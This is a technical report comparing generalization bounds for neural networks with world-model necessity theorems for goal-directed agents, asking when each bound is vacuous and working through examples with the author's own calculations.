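# What nonvacuous generalization bounds suggest for world-model necessity theorems

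## Two kinds of bound, and when a bound is vacuous

A generalization bound guarantees that, with a stated probability, a trained machine-learning model's error on new data stays below a computable number. A world-model necessity theorem applies to an agent, a system that chooses actions to reach goals. It guarantees that if the agent does well enough on enough goals, its behavior must encode a model of its environment, and it gives a formula that limits how inaccurate that model can be. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves the most relevant theorem of this type.

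Both kinds of result end in a number that can be correct but useless. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) gives the example of a guarantee that a neural network's chance of misclassifying a new handwritten digit is below 500%. Researchers call such a bound vacuous because it is correct but no better than what one knows without it. A bound that improves on that is informative, or nonvacuous.

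For a long time, generalization bounds for large neural networks were vacuous. Then Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, computed the first nonvacuous bounds they knew of for trained networks with more parameters than training examples. Other researchers have since found further ways to tighten such bounds. This report examines whether any of these techniques would work on necessity theorems. None of the works discussed here makes that comparison. It is original to this report, as are the calculations marked "own calculation" and every suggestion that a technique might carry over from one field to the other.

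### Training error and test error

Suppose a network sorts images of handwritten digits into two groups, 0 to 4 and 5 to 9. Its training error is the fraction of training images it misclassifies. Its test error is the probability that it misclassifies a new image from the same source. Nobody can observe the test error directly, because it depends on an unknown probability distribution, so people estimate it on images kept out of training. A confidence interval computed from those images is a hold-out bound.

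A low training error is weak evidence of a low test error. Dziugaite and Roy trained a small network, with about 470,000 parameters, on 55,000 images. Its training error was 0.1%, and its test error, measured on held-out images, was 1.8%. They then trained a network of the same design on the same task with randomly assigned labels. The training error still fell to 0.7%, but the test error was 50.8%, about what random guessing would give. Any guarantee about test error must therefore depend on something besides training error. In the simplest guarantee, this is the length of the model's description.

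### The code-length bound

Suppose that someone fixes, before seeing any data, a way to write down every candidate model as a string of bits, and that the trained model takes K bits. Let m be the number of training examples, drawn independently. Then with probability at least 1−α,

test error ≤ training error + √( (K ln 2 + ln(1/α)) / 2m ).

Nowak (2009), in *Errors Bounds in Countably Infinite Spaces*, proves this in a few lines. The proof starts with a single model, chosen before anyone looks at the data. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent bounded quantities, the chance that the model's test error exceeds its error on m training examples by ε or more is at most e^(−2mε²). Setting this bound equal to α gives ε = √(ln(1/α)/(2m)). For 60,000 examples and α = 0.05, ε is 0.005 (own calculation), so with probability at least 95%, the test error of a model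 fixed in advance is less than half a percentage point above its training error.

Training picks the model after looking at the examples and could pick any candidate, so the guarantee has to hold for all of them at once. Nowak splits the permitted failure probability α among the candidates, giving a model of K bits the share α·2^(−K). As long as no model's string is the beginning of another model's string (a prefix code), the Kraft inequality ensures that the shares add up to at most α. The chance that at least one candidate breaks its guarantee is then also at most α. Replacing α with α·2^(−K) in the single-model formula produces the K ln 2 term.

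That term accounts for having chosen the model from many candidates. Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, derives the same formula for a list of M candidates, with ln M in place of K ln 2, and describes it as the "price to pay to learn which of M predictors is the best". K bits can distinguish 2^K candidates, and setting M = 2^K makes the two terms equal. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, interprets the result as a form of Occam's razor: a model that fits many examples and can be written in far fewer bits than there are examples is unlikely to encode arbitrary labels. Storing 55,000 coin flips takes about 55,000 bits, so a model that fits them cannot have a very short description, and the K ln 2 term in its bound is large.

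A modest modern network with a million parameters at 32 bits each has K = 32 million, so K ln 2 is about 22.2 million. With α = 0.05, the confidence term ln(1/α) is about 3, which is negligible by comparison. For 60,000 examples, the denominator 2m is 120,000, so the quotient is about 185 and its square root is about 13.6 (own calculation). The upper bound on the test error is therefore the training error plus 13.6, which is vacuous because the test error cannot exceed 1.

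Even if the network makes no mistakes on its training data, the bound drops below 1 only if the description shrinks from 32 million bits to about 173,000, or the training set grows from 60,000 examples to about 11 million (own calculation).

A bound below 1 can still be vacuous, because the proper comparison is the trivial baseline, the error that a guess is sure to achieve without looking at the model. On a two-way choice, a coin flip has an error of 1/2, so a bound of 0.6 is vacuous even though it is a possible error rate. For the bound to fall below 1/2, a network of a million parameters would need a description of at most about 43,000 bits, or some five kilobytes (own calculation). The baseline depends on the problem. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) deals with models that predict the next token (a word or piece of a word)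 from a vocabulary of V tokens, where a random guess has an error of 1−1/V. With 50,000 tokens that is 0.99998, so a bound of 0.97 would be informative even though it looks terrible.

The 13.6 is partly an artifact of counting 32 bits for every parameter, which is crude. But subtler measures of a network's complexity had the same problem. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* lists bounds based on the margin around the decision boundary, the VC dimension (a count of how many examples a class of models can label in every possible way) and the size of the weight matrices. All of them become vacuous for networks of the scale people typically use on standard image benchmarks.

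### Agents, goals and world models

A small example can explain most of the terms used in necessity theorems. A courier moves between the ground floor and the third floor of a building. The state is the floor the courier is on, and the two actions are taking the elevator and taking the stairs. The elevator works on 7 attempts in 10, and the door to the stairwell is unlocked half the time; otherwise the courier stays put. These figures are transition probabilities, the chance of each next state given the present state and an action. A world model, as the term is used here, is an estimate of the transition probabilities. Some researchers use the term for a representation of the present state alone, such as the position on a game board, but Richens and colleagues require a model that predicts what happens next.

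Suppose the courier's goal is to reach the third floor on the next move and return to the ground floor on the move after that. This goal has two sub-goals to meet in order, so its depth n is 2. The courier's habits amount to a goal-conditioned agent, which is a rule that takes the history so far and a stated goal and returns an action. The best plan is to take the elevator both ways, which succeeds with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. A courier who rides up but tries the stairs on the way down succeeds with probability 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. Regret, written δ, is the fraction by which the agent's chance of success falls short of the best possible chance, here 1 − 0.35/0.49, or about 0.29. Regret differs from the failure rate, since the best plan has zero regret but fails with probability 0.51.

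The theorem of Richens and colleagues covers any agent whose regret is at most δ on every goal up to depth n. The agent must fully observe its environment, which must have finitely many states, fixed transition probabilities, and a way to reach every state from every other. From the agent's choices alone, an outsider can estimate every transition probability, with an error bound that shrinks as the goals get deeper or the regret gets smaller. The outsider does this by setting goals that amount to bets. If the courier must declare at the start whether the elevator will work often or rarely, and wins only if the declaration turns out right, a courier with low regret will declare whichever is likelier, which reveals something about the 0.7.

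This claim is about the information in the agent's policy. Richens and colleagues note that they prove the policy contains a world model, but not that the agent uses it for planning or anything else.

It has been clear for decades that an agent can use a world model to act well. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, points out that such results show that a world model is sufficient but leave open whether a capable agent needs one. An early attempt to prove necessity was the good regulator theorem of Conant and Ashby (1970), usually summarized as "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Richens and colleagues object that it establishes only that a certain kind of controller has a deterministic policy, and a policy that takes the same action in every state would qualify. The newer theorems avoid this problem by requiring competence across many goals. Richens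 and colleagues limit the worst-case regret over a set of goals, whereas Nayebi limits the average regret over a distribution of goals. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, study what agents must hold in memory when they do not know which of several environments they are in.

### Side by side

| | Code-length bound | World-model theorem |
|---|---|---|
| What goes in | Training error on m examples; description length K | Largest regret δ on goals up to depth n |
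| What the number limits | The model's error on new data | The error of the transition probabilities recovered from the agent's choices |
| What raises the number | A longer description | More regret |
| What lowers it | More examples | Deeper goals |
| How it can fail | With probability up to α, through an unlucky draw of examples | Only if an assumption is false |
| Trivial baseline | 1/2 on a two-way choice | 1/2, from guessing 1/2 for every transition |
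| When the number is empty | K is large compared with m | Regret is near 1, or the goals are shallow |

The baseline in the right-hand column comes from guessing without any knowledge of the agent. A transition probability lies between 0 and 1, so a guess of 1/2 is never off by more than 1/2. An error bound of 0.6 therefore adds nothing. If the theorem guaranteed only that much for the courier's building, the recovered probability for the elevator could be 0.1, so a model in which the elevator hardly ever works would satisfy the guarantee.

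The columns are alike, but the difference in the top row matters for everything that comes later. The inputs to the code-length bound can be measured directly. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) explains that one can train the model by any method, then substitute its training error and the size of its stored file into the bound. Regret is harder to measure because it compares the agent with the best possible plan. Finding the best plan for the courier requires knowing that the elevator works 7 times in 10, which is the fact the theorem is supposed to recover. In a simulated environment, the experimenter has the true probabilities and can calculate regret. Outside simulation, regret is closer to an assumption than a measurement.

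A formula that is correct and moves in the right direction can be useful whatever number it gives. We can learn from it that more data helps, or that an agent able to pursue longer goals must encode a finer model. The number matters when someone uses the formula to support a claim about one particular system. Dziugaite and Roy trained one network on correct labels and another on random labels. The first errs on 1.8% of new images and the second on half. At 32 bits per parameter, the code-length bound is just under 10 for both (own calculation), so it can't be the reason to trust the first. Dziugaite and Roy make the general point that a bound can explain why a network generalizes only if it is nonvacuous for networks and data sets of the size in question.

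The same holds for a claim that a trained agent contains a world model. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At every depth they tested, every agent had a regret of 1 on some goals, so δ = 1 and the theorem guarantees nothing about any of them. Richens and colleagues still recovered transition probabilities from these agents with a low average error, which nobody could have predicted from the theorem's bound.

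## How the world-model theorem turns success into a bound on model error

The theorem of Richens and colleagues limits the error of each transition probability separately. Let P be the chance that the environment moves from state s to state s′ when the agent takes action a, and let P̂ be the estimate that an outsider recovers from the agent's choices. If the agent's regret is at most δ on every goal up to depth n, where n is greater than 1, then

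|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1−P) / ((n−1)(1−δ)) ).

For the courier's elevator, P is 0.7. If the courier's regret stays within 0.5 on every goal up to depth 21, the error is at most 0.205. If it stays within 0.5 up to depth 201, the error is at most 0.065 (own calculation).

The theorem bears on a dispute about whether capable agents need a world model. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed that the world is its own best model, so an agent could behave intelligently by responding to what it senses, without an internal representation of its surroundings. Researchers have since trained agents that handle a wide range of tasks without an explicit model. Accurate models of real environments are hard to learn, so avoiding that step would be valuable. The theorem implies that an agent that meets its conditions cannot avoid learning a model, because its policy determines the environment's transition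 probabilities to within the error above, however the agent was trained.

### The conditions

Besides meeting the conditions given earlier, the environment must have at least two actions and be a controlled Markov process, meaning the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. The agent's policy must be deterministic, so the same history and goal always produce the same action.

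A sub-goal specifies which states or actions count as success and whether they must occur now, at the next step, or eventually, with no deadline. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals or a choice between several such sequences. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that can either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. A goal's depth is the length of its longest sequence.

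The regret condition covers every goal of this kind up to depth n. Richens and colleagues assume nothing else about the agent, so it need not be rational or have consistent beliefs.

### Betting on the elevator

The proof relies on diagnostic goals, which are bets like the one described earlier. To recover the elevator's 0.7, an outsider could set the courier this goal, for some number of trials N and some threshold r:

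- either take the elevator as the very first move, and then have at most r of N attempts to ride up from the ground floor succeed;
- or take the stairs as the very first move, and then have more than r of the N attempts succeed.

The courier's first move is a declaration. After that, the courier has to keep returning to the ground floor and trying the elevator, and cannot change how often it works.

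The declaration uses one sub-goal. Each trial uses two, because the courier must first be on the ground floor and take the elevator, then either arrive on the third floor or fail to. N trials therefore require a goal of depth 2N+1, so an agent that is competent up to depth n can face N = (n−1)/2 trials. This formula requires n to be odd. At depth 100, for example, there is room for only 49 trials, and the last sub-goal goes unused.

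The next step is to find the best possible chance of winning each bet. The number of successful rides, X, follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in N tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability P. The best chance of winning "at most r" is the probability that X ≤ r, but Richens and colleagues have to show that the courier's choice of how to return to the ground floor doesn't change this. They imagine an extra action that returns the agent to the starting state immediately and with certainty. Adding an option cannot lower the best achievable chance of success, and with this one the best chance is exactly the binomial probability. They then show that an agent without the extra action can do equally well. There are finitely many states and each is reachable from every other, so an agent that keeps trying will return with probability 1, and there is no deadline for doing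 so.

Now consider an agent that declares "at most r". Its chance of winning is at most the probability that X ≤ r. If its regret is no more than δ, that probability must be at least 1−δ times the probability that X > r, or the other bet would have been too much better. The two probabilities add up to 1, so

Pr(X ≤ r) ≥ (1−δ)/(2−δ).

If the agent declares "more than r", the same guarantee holds for Pr(X > r). With no regret, the right-hand side is 1/2, so the agent picks the more likely side. At a regret of 0.5 it is 1/3, so the agent may pick the less likely side as long as that side's probability is at least 1/3.

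The outsider starts with r = 0 and raises it one step at a time. "More than 0 successes" is usually an attractive bet, while "more than N successes" is impossible, so at some point the agent must switch from "more than" to "at most". The first threshold at which it declares "at most" is r\*. The table shows the possible values of r\* for the courier with N = 10 (own calculation).

| r | Chance of at most r successes | Chance of more than r | Declaration with no regret | Declaration with regret up to 0.5 |
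|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | more than 5 | more than 5 |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | more than 6 | either |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | at most 7 | either |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | at most 8 | at most 8 |

A courier with no regret switches at 7, the median number of successes, so the outsider's estimate is 7/10. A courier with a regret of up to 0.5 might switch at 6, 7 or 8, which gives an estimate between 0.6 and 0.8. A courier who inconsistently declared "at most" at 6 and "more than" at 7 would also be within the permitted regret, and the first switch would still fall in this range.

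### From the switch to the formula

The agent declared "at most" at r\* and "more than" at r\*−1, so Pr(X ≤ r\*) and Pr(X ≥ r\*) are both at least (1−δ)/(2−δ). Therefore, r\* can't be far out in either tail of the distribution. Richens and colleagues bound its distance from the mean with the one-sided Chebyshev inequality. Under this inequality, the probability that a random quantity lies t or more standard deviations above its mean is at most 1/(1+t²), and the same bound holds below the mean.

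The mean of X is NP and its standard deviation is √(NP(1−P)). If r\* lies t standard deviations above the mean, then 1/(1+t²) must be at least (1−δ)/(2−δ), which rearranges to t² ≤ 1/(1−δ). So r\* differs from NP by at most √(NP(1−P)/(1−δ)). Dividing by N bounds the error of the estimate r\*/N, and replacing N by (n−1)/2 gives the theorem.

For the courier with ten trials and a regret of up to 0.5, the formula gives an error bound of 0.205, although the table shows that the error cannot exceed 0.1. The formula is looser because it relies on Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a given mean and standard deviation and so does not use the binomial's shape.

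Richens and colleagues derive a second result for agents with near-zero regret and deep goals, using the Berry–Esseen theorem, which limits how far a binomial distribution can be from a normal one. The error scales as δ/√n plus a term proportional to 1/n. For an agent with zero regret, only the 1/n term remains, whereas the general formula still shrinks only as 1/√n. The second result is an approximation, valid only if δ² is much smaller than 1 and NP(1−P) is much larger than 1.

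### Why deeper goals demand a finer model

Suppose the courier acts as if the elevator worked 6 times in 10. With ten trials, this courier declares "at most 6" at r = 6, which wins with probability 0.35, while the other bet would win with probability 0.65. The regret is 0.46. With 100 trials, the same courier declares "at most 60" at r = 60. The true average is 70 successes, so this bet wins about 2% of the time and the regret is about 0.98 (own calculation). The same mistake causes much more regret over 100 trials than over ten, so an agent that keeps its regret low on deep goals can't be making it.

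The formula also implies, as Richens and colleagues conclude, that for any regret δ below 1, a large enough goal depth n makes the recovered model as accurate as one likes. At a regret of 0.99, the factor 1−δ is 0.01, so n−1 has to be a hundred times larger than for an agent with no regret to give the same error bound. This holds only if the agent keeps its regret below δ on those much deeper goals, and the courier example shows how quickly a fixed mistake pushes regret towards 1.

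The error bound depends on P, and is largest for transitions that happen half the time and zero for those that always or never happen. If a transition is impossible, an agent whose regret is below 1 will never bet on it happening more than 0 times, so the agent switches at r = 0 and the estimate is exactly 0.

The estimate can miss rare transitions even when the agent is optimal. Suppose a transition has probability 0.01 and the agent has no regret on goals up to depth 101. That depth allows 50 trials, and the chance that the transition never occurs in them is about 0.61, so the agent bets on "at most 0" and the estimate is 0 (own calculation). At this depth, the agent behaves exactly as it would if the transition were impossible. Richens and colleagues note more generally that the relative error can become very large when the transition probability is small, so an agent with some regret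 or a limited horizon need not have learned about low-probability transitions at all.

### The extraction algorithm

Richens and colleagues also write the proof out as an algorithm. It needs only the agent's policy and the user's choice of a transition, a second action to serve as the alternative declaration, and a number of trials N. The algorithm raises the threshold until the agent's first action switches. Because it uses only that first action for each goal, the agent doesn't have to carry out the N trials.

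The printed version differs slightly from the one in the proof of the general bound. It starts at a threshold of 1 rather than 0 and returns (r\*−½)/N, the estimate from the small-regret analysis. For an impossible transition it would return 1/(2N), where the formula guarantees exactly 0 (own calculation). The discrepancy is 0.01 with 50 trials. Starting from 0 and returning r\*/N removes it.

To recover a whole model, the user repeats the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 combinations. With N = 50, checking thresholds one at a time could take up to 51 questions per combination, but Richens and colleagues note that a binary search would be much faster. It needs at most six questions per combination, or 12,000 for the whole environment (own calculation).

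The number of questions is manageable, but each one is complicated because a diagnostic goal formally lists every order in which the successes and failures could occur. Ten trials can turn out in 1,024 orders and 50 trials in about 10¹⁵ (own calculation), so Richens and colleagues also give a simpler algorithm, which they used in their experiment. It first tests whether the agent treats success or failure as more likely in a single trial. If success is more likely, it offers the agent a choice between N successes in a row and k failures in a row, and raises k until the agent prefers the successes. For the courier with N = 10, ten successes in a row have a probability of 0.028. Two failures in a row have a probability of 0.09 and three have 0.027, so a courier with no regret first prefers the successes at k = 3. The algorithm then solves P¹⁰ = (1−P)^2.5 and returns about 0.72 (own calculation).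 Its error bounds are weaker than those of the full algorithm.

The theorem assumes low regret on every goal up to depth n, but its proof and both algorithms use only the agent's performance on a small set of goals, the bets. The conclusion would still hold if the agent did badly on every other goal.

### Agents that look one step ahead

At n = 1 the formula divides by zero and puts no limit on the error. This could mean that agents with such short horizons don't need a world model, or only that the proof doesn't cover them. Richens and colleagues answer this with a theorem about myopic agents, whose goals all concern the state right after their first action. Even if a myopic agent is optimal on all of these goals, its choices put no limit on any transition probability.

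The proof constructs different environments in which the same choices are optimal. A myopic agent that wants to land in some set of states picks the action most likely to take it there. Suppose a building's elevator and stairs work with the same probability p. Both actions are then equally good for every one-step goal, so whatever the courier chooses is optimal, whether p is 0.01 or 0.99. Knowing the courier's choice for every one-step goal therefore doesn't rule out any value of p.

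If a courier in the original building takes the elevator whenever the goal is to be on the third floor at the next step, the outsider learns that the elevator is at least as reliable as the stairs. But each one's reliability could still be anywhere between 0 and 1. A diagnostic goal avoids this problem by making the first action part of the goal, so that the courier's first action is a bet on whether the elevator will succeed many times or few times. The chances of these two outcomes add up to 1, so learning which is larger puts a limit on P itself.

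Richens and colleagues describe the trivial bound as an error of 1, the most that two probabilities can differ. The trivial baseline of 1/2 doesn't contradict this, since it doesn't require observing an agent.

### What it means for the policy to contain a model

Richens and colleagues compare their theorem to two familiar problems. Planning starts from an environment and a goal and finds a policy. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from an environment and a policy and infers the goal. Their theorem starts from a policy and the goals given to it and infers the environment. They call the policy "informationally equivalent" to a world model because an outsider can calculate the model from the policy.

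This claim is weaker than it may seem. Suppose the courier has no idea how often the elevator works but carries a card, written by somebody else, that lists the right first move for every bet. We can work out the 0.7 from the courier's answers as well as from an expert's, so the policy contains a world model in the theorem's sense. Whoever wrote the card needed the information, but the courier doesn't plan with it. Richens and colleagues leave planning aside and make no claim about what an agent can be said to know.

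*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to randomized policies and partly observed environments. It adds that the goals in the original proof don't require the agent to move intelligently around the world. An agent that wanders at random could win the bets if it can tell which of two events is more likely. This makes the competence assumption easier to satisfy in one respect, since the agent needs little skill at navigation. It also makes the result less surprising, because offering the agent these bets is close to asking it for the probabilities.

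The recovered model describes the true environment, which may differ from what the agent believes. An agent that had learned an accurate model but planned badly would have high regret, and the algorithm might recover nothing useful from it. A researcher who examined the network's internal activations might still find the model. Interpretability researchers look for models this way, often by training a second model to read the state of the world from the activations. The theorem's approach has the advantage of needing only the policy, so it would work on a system whose weights are private.

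Richens and colleagues also describe a variant for recovering what the agent believes. It assumes that the agent's choices are within δ of the best according to its own model, rather than in the real environment. The same algorithm then returns the agent's model, with the same error bound. But this variant assumes that the agent has a model, so it can't be used to prove that one is necessary.

### Causal models from changing conditions

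The 2025 theorem concerns agents that cope with many goals in one environment. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves an earlier result about agents that have one objective but must cope with many changes to their environment. The agent makes a single decision, such as a diagnosis, and receives a payoff, or utility, that depends on the decision and the state of the world. The environment is a causal Bayesian network, a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects, with a table of probabilities for each variable given its direct causes. A change is an intervention on the network, such as fixing a variable at some value, and the agent knows which change has occurred.

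Richens and Everitt measure regret as the expected utility an agent loses compared with the best policy, with utilities scaled from 0 to 1. If the regret is zero under every mixture of such interventions, the agent's policies determine the causal graph and its probabilities for every variable that influences the utility. If the regret is at most δ, the policies determine the graph and probabilities approximately.

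As in the 2025 proof, the outsider looks for the point at which the agent switches actions. Suppose a doctor is deciding whether to give a drug. Treating is worth 0.5 more than not treating if the patient is infected and 0.5 less if the patient is healthy. The outsider knows these values but not the infection rate on a certain ward, which is 80%. On that ward, treating is better by 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.3 on average. The outsider tells the doctor that a patient comes from the ward with probability q, and otherwise from a group in which everyone is healthy. The doctor should withhold the drug when q is small and give it when q is large. The two options are equally good when 0.3q = 0.5(1−q), so q = 0.625. If the outsider sees the doctor switch at 0.625, they can work back to the 0.3 and then to the 80% (own calculation).

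A doctor with regret may switch too early or too late. If the regret can be up to 0.05, the switch can come anywhere between about 0.56 and 0.69, so the estimated infection rate can range from 73% to 89%. With a regret of up to 0.1, the estimate can range from 67% to 100% (own calculation). Richens and Everitt show that for small δ, the error in the estimated advantage of one decision over another is proportional to δ. In this example, the error is roughly δ divided by the switching point, or 0.08 for a regret of 0.05.

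To learn whether another illness causes the infection, the outsider runs the procedure twice, once with the other illness forced to be present and once with it forced to be absent. If the infection rate differs, there is a causal link. With a regret of 0.05, a small difference between the two estimates might come from the doctor's mistakes. Richens and Everitt include a link only if the ranges of possible infection rates don't overlap, so the recovered graph has no false links but may lack weak ones. They tested a version of the method on 1,000 random environments with two hidden variables. Even when the permitted regret was 30% of the difference in expected utility between the two decisions, the method identified the direction of causation in about 90% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

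The proof requires that the agent's decision not affect the variables that determine its payoff, that no single decision be best under all conditions, and that the outsider know the utility function. The first requirement excludes most control problems, although Richens and Everitt expect that it can be relaxed. The result holds for almost all environments, except for finely tuned ones in which a variable's influence on expected utility cancels exactly. Richens and Everitt also prove a converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to achieve low regret, with the regret growing in proportion to the model's error. Nayebi points out that their necessity result depends on worst-case regret and deterministic policies, and recovers the same level of causal knowledge from average regret.

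A causal model contains more information than a table of transition probabilities. If two variables change in the same time step, the transition probabilities may not determine which one causes the other. Richens and colleagues infer that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals.

The two theorems also depend on regret in different ways. With zero regret, the 2024 theorem recovers the causal model exactly, because the outsider can vary q continuously and find the precise point of indifference. The 2025 theorem generally leaves some error even for a perfect agent, because the threshold r moves in whole steps and the depth of the goals limits the number of steps. For the 2024 theorem, Richens and Everitt prove that the error in each probability is zero when δ is zero and grows linearly while δ is small, but the slope depends on the environment.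 To recover a variable several links away from the utility, the outsider has to work back through the variables in between, dividing at each step by a quantity that may be close to zero. Nobody can calculate the slope without already knowing a good deal about the environment. The 2025 formula contains only n, δ and P, and since P(1−P) is at most 1/4, we can calculate a limit on the error from n and δ alone.

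## When the world-model bound says nothing

Since P(1−P) is never more than 1/4, Richens and colleagues' bound on the error is at most 1/(2√(N(1−δ))), where N is the number of trials in a bet and δ is the agent's largest regret. For a courier who can handle ten trials with a regret of up to 0.2, this comes to 0.18 (own calculation). To judge whether 0.18 is a useful bound, we need to compare it with the error someone could achieve without watching the courier.

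### Guessing without an agent

The simplest option is to guess 1/2 for every transition probability, which is never off by more than 1/2. The theorem's bound falls below 1/2 as soon as N(1−δ) exceeds 1. With a regret of 0.2, two trials are enough, so the agent only has to handle goals of depth 5. Even with a regret of 0.99, 101 trials are enough, which means a depth of 203 (own calculation).

This is a low bar, because most transitions are rare or impossible in an environment with many states. The probabilities of all the possible next states add up to 1, so with |S| states their average is 1/|S|. A model that predicts 0 for every transition is wrong by exactly P each time, so its average error is exactly 1/|S|, which is 0.05 with 20 states and 0.001 with 1,000. The average error can therefore be very low even though the model is useless for planning.

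For a single transition, the theorem's bound is smaller than the error from predicting 0 only if

P/(1−P) > 2/((n−1)(1−δ)).

An agent with a regret of at most 0.04 on goals up to depth 51 meets this condition only for transitions with a probability above 0.04. The condition's right-hand side equals 1/(N(1−δ)), so at low regret the transition must happen roughly once or more, on average, in the N trials. If an action were equally likely to lead to any of 1,000 next states, an agent with a regret of 0.04 would need to handle goals of depth 2,083 before the bound improved on estimating every probability as zero (own calculation).

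Predicting 0 for every next state gives a total error of 1, however many states there are. If only k next states are possible, the theorem's bounds add up to at most √((k−1)/(N(1−δ))), because the bound is zero for the impossible ones. The guarantee is therefore better overall than predicting 0 whenever N(1−δ) is greater than k−1 (own calculation). This condition depends on how many outcomes each action can have, not on the size of the environment. The courier's elevator has two outcomes, so a couple of trials are enough. An action with 1,000 possible outcomes might need more than 1,000 trials.

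### The depth needed for a useful answer

Beating a guess is a minimal requirement. Someone planning with the recovered model will want a particular accuracy, and the formula gives the goal depth that guarantees it. The table lists these depths for a transition that happens half the time, which is the hardest case (own calculation). The last column uses the corresponding bound for agents that choose partly at random, from *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*.

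| Largest error allowed | Depth, deterministic agent, regret up to 0.2 | Depth, deterministic agent, regret up to 0.9 | Depth, randomized agent, regret up to 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 17 | 127 | 55 |
| 0.1 | 65 | 501 | 159 |
| 0.05 | 251 | 2,001 | 519 |
| 0.01 | 6,251 | 50,001 | 10,461 |

Halving the error takes about four times the depth. To pin down a probability to within 0.01, the agent must handle bets on 3,125 attempts at the same transition, with a chance of winning never more than 20% short of the best possible. An agent that manages only ten sub-goals in order may still be very capable, but the theorem guarantees little about what it knows.

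A regret limit of 0.5 or more is also trivial for an agent that can randomize. Suppose the courier flips a coin before each bet. The chances of the two sides add up to 1, so the courier wins half the time, however often the elevator works. The best possible chance of winning is at most 1, so the courier's regret is at most 0.5. The courier can therefore meet the limit without knowing anything about the elevator, which is why the bound for randomized agents requires a regret below 0.5. A limit of 0.5 is still informative about a deterministic courier, who can't hedge in this way. One who always declares "at most" will do so even for "at most 0 successes in ten", which almost never happens, and will have a regret close to 1.

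The same paper proves a bound for deterministic agents that shrinks faster, in proportion to (log n)/n rather than 1/√n. It needs only simple goals that offer a choice between a run of successes and a run of failures. With the constants as printed and a regret of 0.2, this bound stays above 1/2 until goal depth 109. For a transition that happens half the time, it is weaker than the 1/√n bound until a depth of about 40,000, where the 1/√n bound is already 0.004 (own calculation). The last line of the proof also seems to drop a factor, and restoring it would raise both depths. The 1/√n bound is therefore more useful for getting a number for an actual agent.

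### Agents that lost some of their bets

So far the bound has been too large to be informative because the goals were shallow or the transitions rare. It is also uninformative if the agent fails the theorem's condition, as happened in the experiment by Richens and colleagues.

Richens and colleagues used a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and allowed each state-action pair at most five possible next states so that reaching a given state would take some skill. For each of 11 record lengths between 500 and 10,000 steps, they trained ten agents on different records of random wandering. Each agent estimated the transition probabilities from its record, then answered every bet by picking the side that its estimates made more likely. Richens and colleagues then recovered a model from each agent's choices, using their simplified algorithm with goals up to 600 steps deep.

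Because every agent had a regret of 1 on some goals, 1−δ is zero in the formula and the bound is infinite.

A small error in a world model can produce a regret of almost 1. Suppose a courier thinks an elevator works 65% of the time, when it actually works 70% of the time, and has to bet on either 100 successes in a row or k failures in a row. The courier should switch to betting on the successes at k = 30, but doesn't do so until k = 42. At k = 41, the courier bets on 41 failures in a row, which is about a million times less likely than 100 successes in a row, so the regret is 0.999999. But the courier chooses correctly in 88 of the 100 bets from k = 1 to k = 100 (own calculation), so the average regret is much lower than the worst case.

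*World Models in Pieces* (2026) analyzes agents in this situation, which act well according to their own model but badly in the real environment. Let Δ measure the error in the agent's model at each step, so that the chance of meeting a goal of depth n differs between the model and reality by at most nΔ. Let δ be the agent's regret by the standards of its own model, γ its regret in reality, and V the best possible chance of success in reality. Rearranging the inequalities in the proof gives

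Δ > (γ−δ)V / ((2−δ)n).

If an agent plans well and still fails, the formula gives a minimum error for its model, but this minimum can also be too small to be informative. For the courier who thinks the elevator works 65% of the time, V is the chance of 100 successes in a row, about 3 in 10¹⁶. With n = 201, the formula implies that the model is wrong by at least 8 × 10⁻¹⁹ (own calculation), while the true error is 0.05.

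### The recovered models were accurate anyway

The table gives the average error of the recovered probabilities for five of the training lengths, as reported by Richens and colleagues. The last column is the error we'd expect in the agent's own estimates from sampling noise alone if it tried every state-action pair equally often and each pair had five equally likely next states (own calculation).

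| Steps of training | Tries per state and action | Error, goals of depth 10 | Error, depth 50 | Error, depth 600 | Expected from sampling alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 | 0.131 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.137 | 0.108 | 0.104 | 0.097 |
| 2,000 | 20 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 | 0.070 |
| 5,000 | 50 | 0.082 | 0.048 | 0.044 | 0.045 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 | 0.032 |

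For agents trained for 1,000 or more steps, the errors at depth 600 are close to the last column. With 500 steps the error is higher, at 0.155 against 0.131, probably because so short a random walk barely tries some state-action pairs. Almost all the remaining error therefore seems to come from the agents' own estimates, which the algorithm recovers faithfully. Asking deeper questions helps up to a depth of about 50 or 100, after which only more training reduces the error.

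Whether these errors are small depends on what the average covers. Richens and colleagues describe it as covering every combination of state, action and next state, in which case predicting 0 for every probability would give an average error of 0.05. No agent trained on 3,000 steps or fewer would beat that baseline at any depth, and no agent would beat it at depth 10. But the larger errors in the table don't fit this description. Two probability distributions over the same 20 states can differ by at most 2 in total, or 0.1 per state on average, so an agent whose estimates add up to 1 can't have an average error of 0.155.

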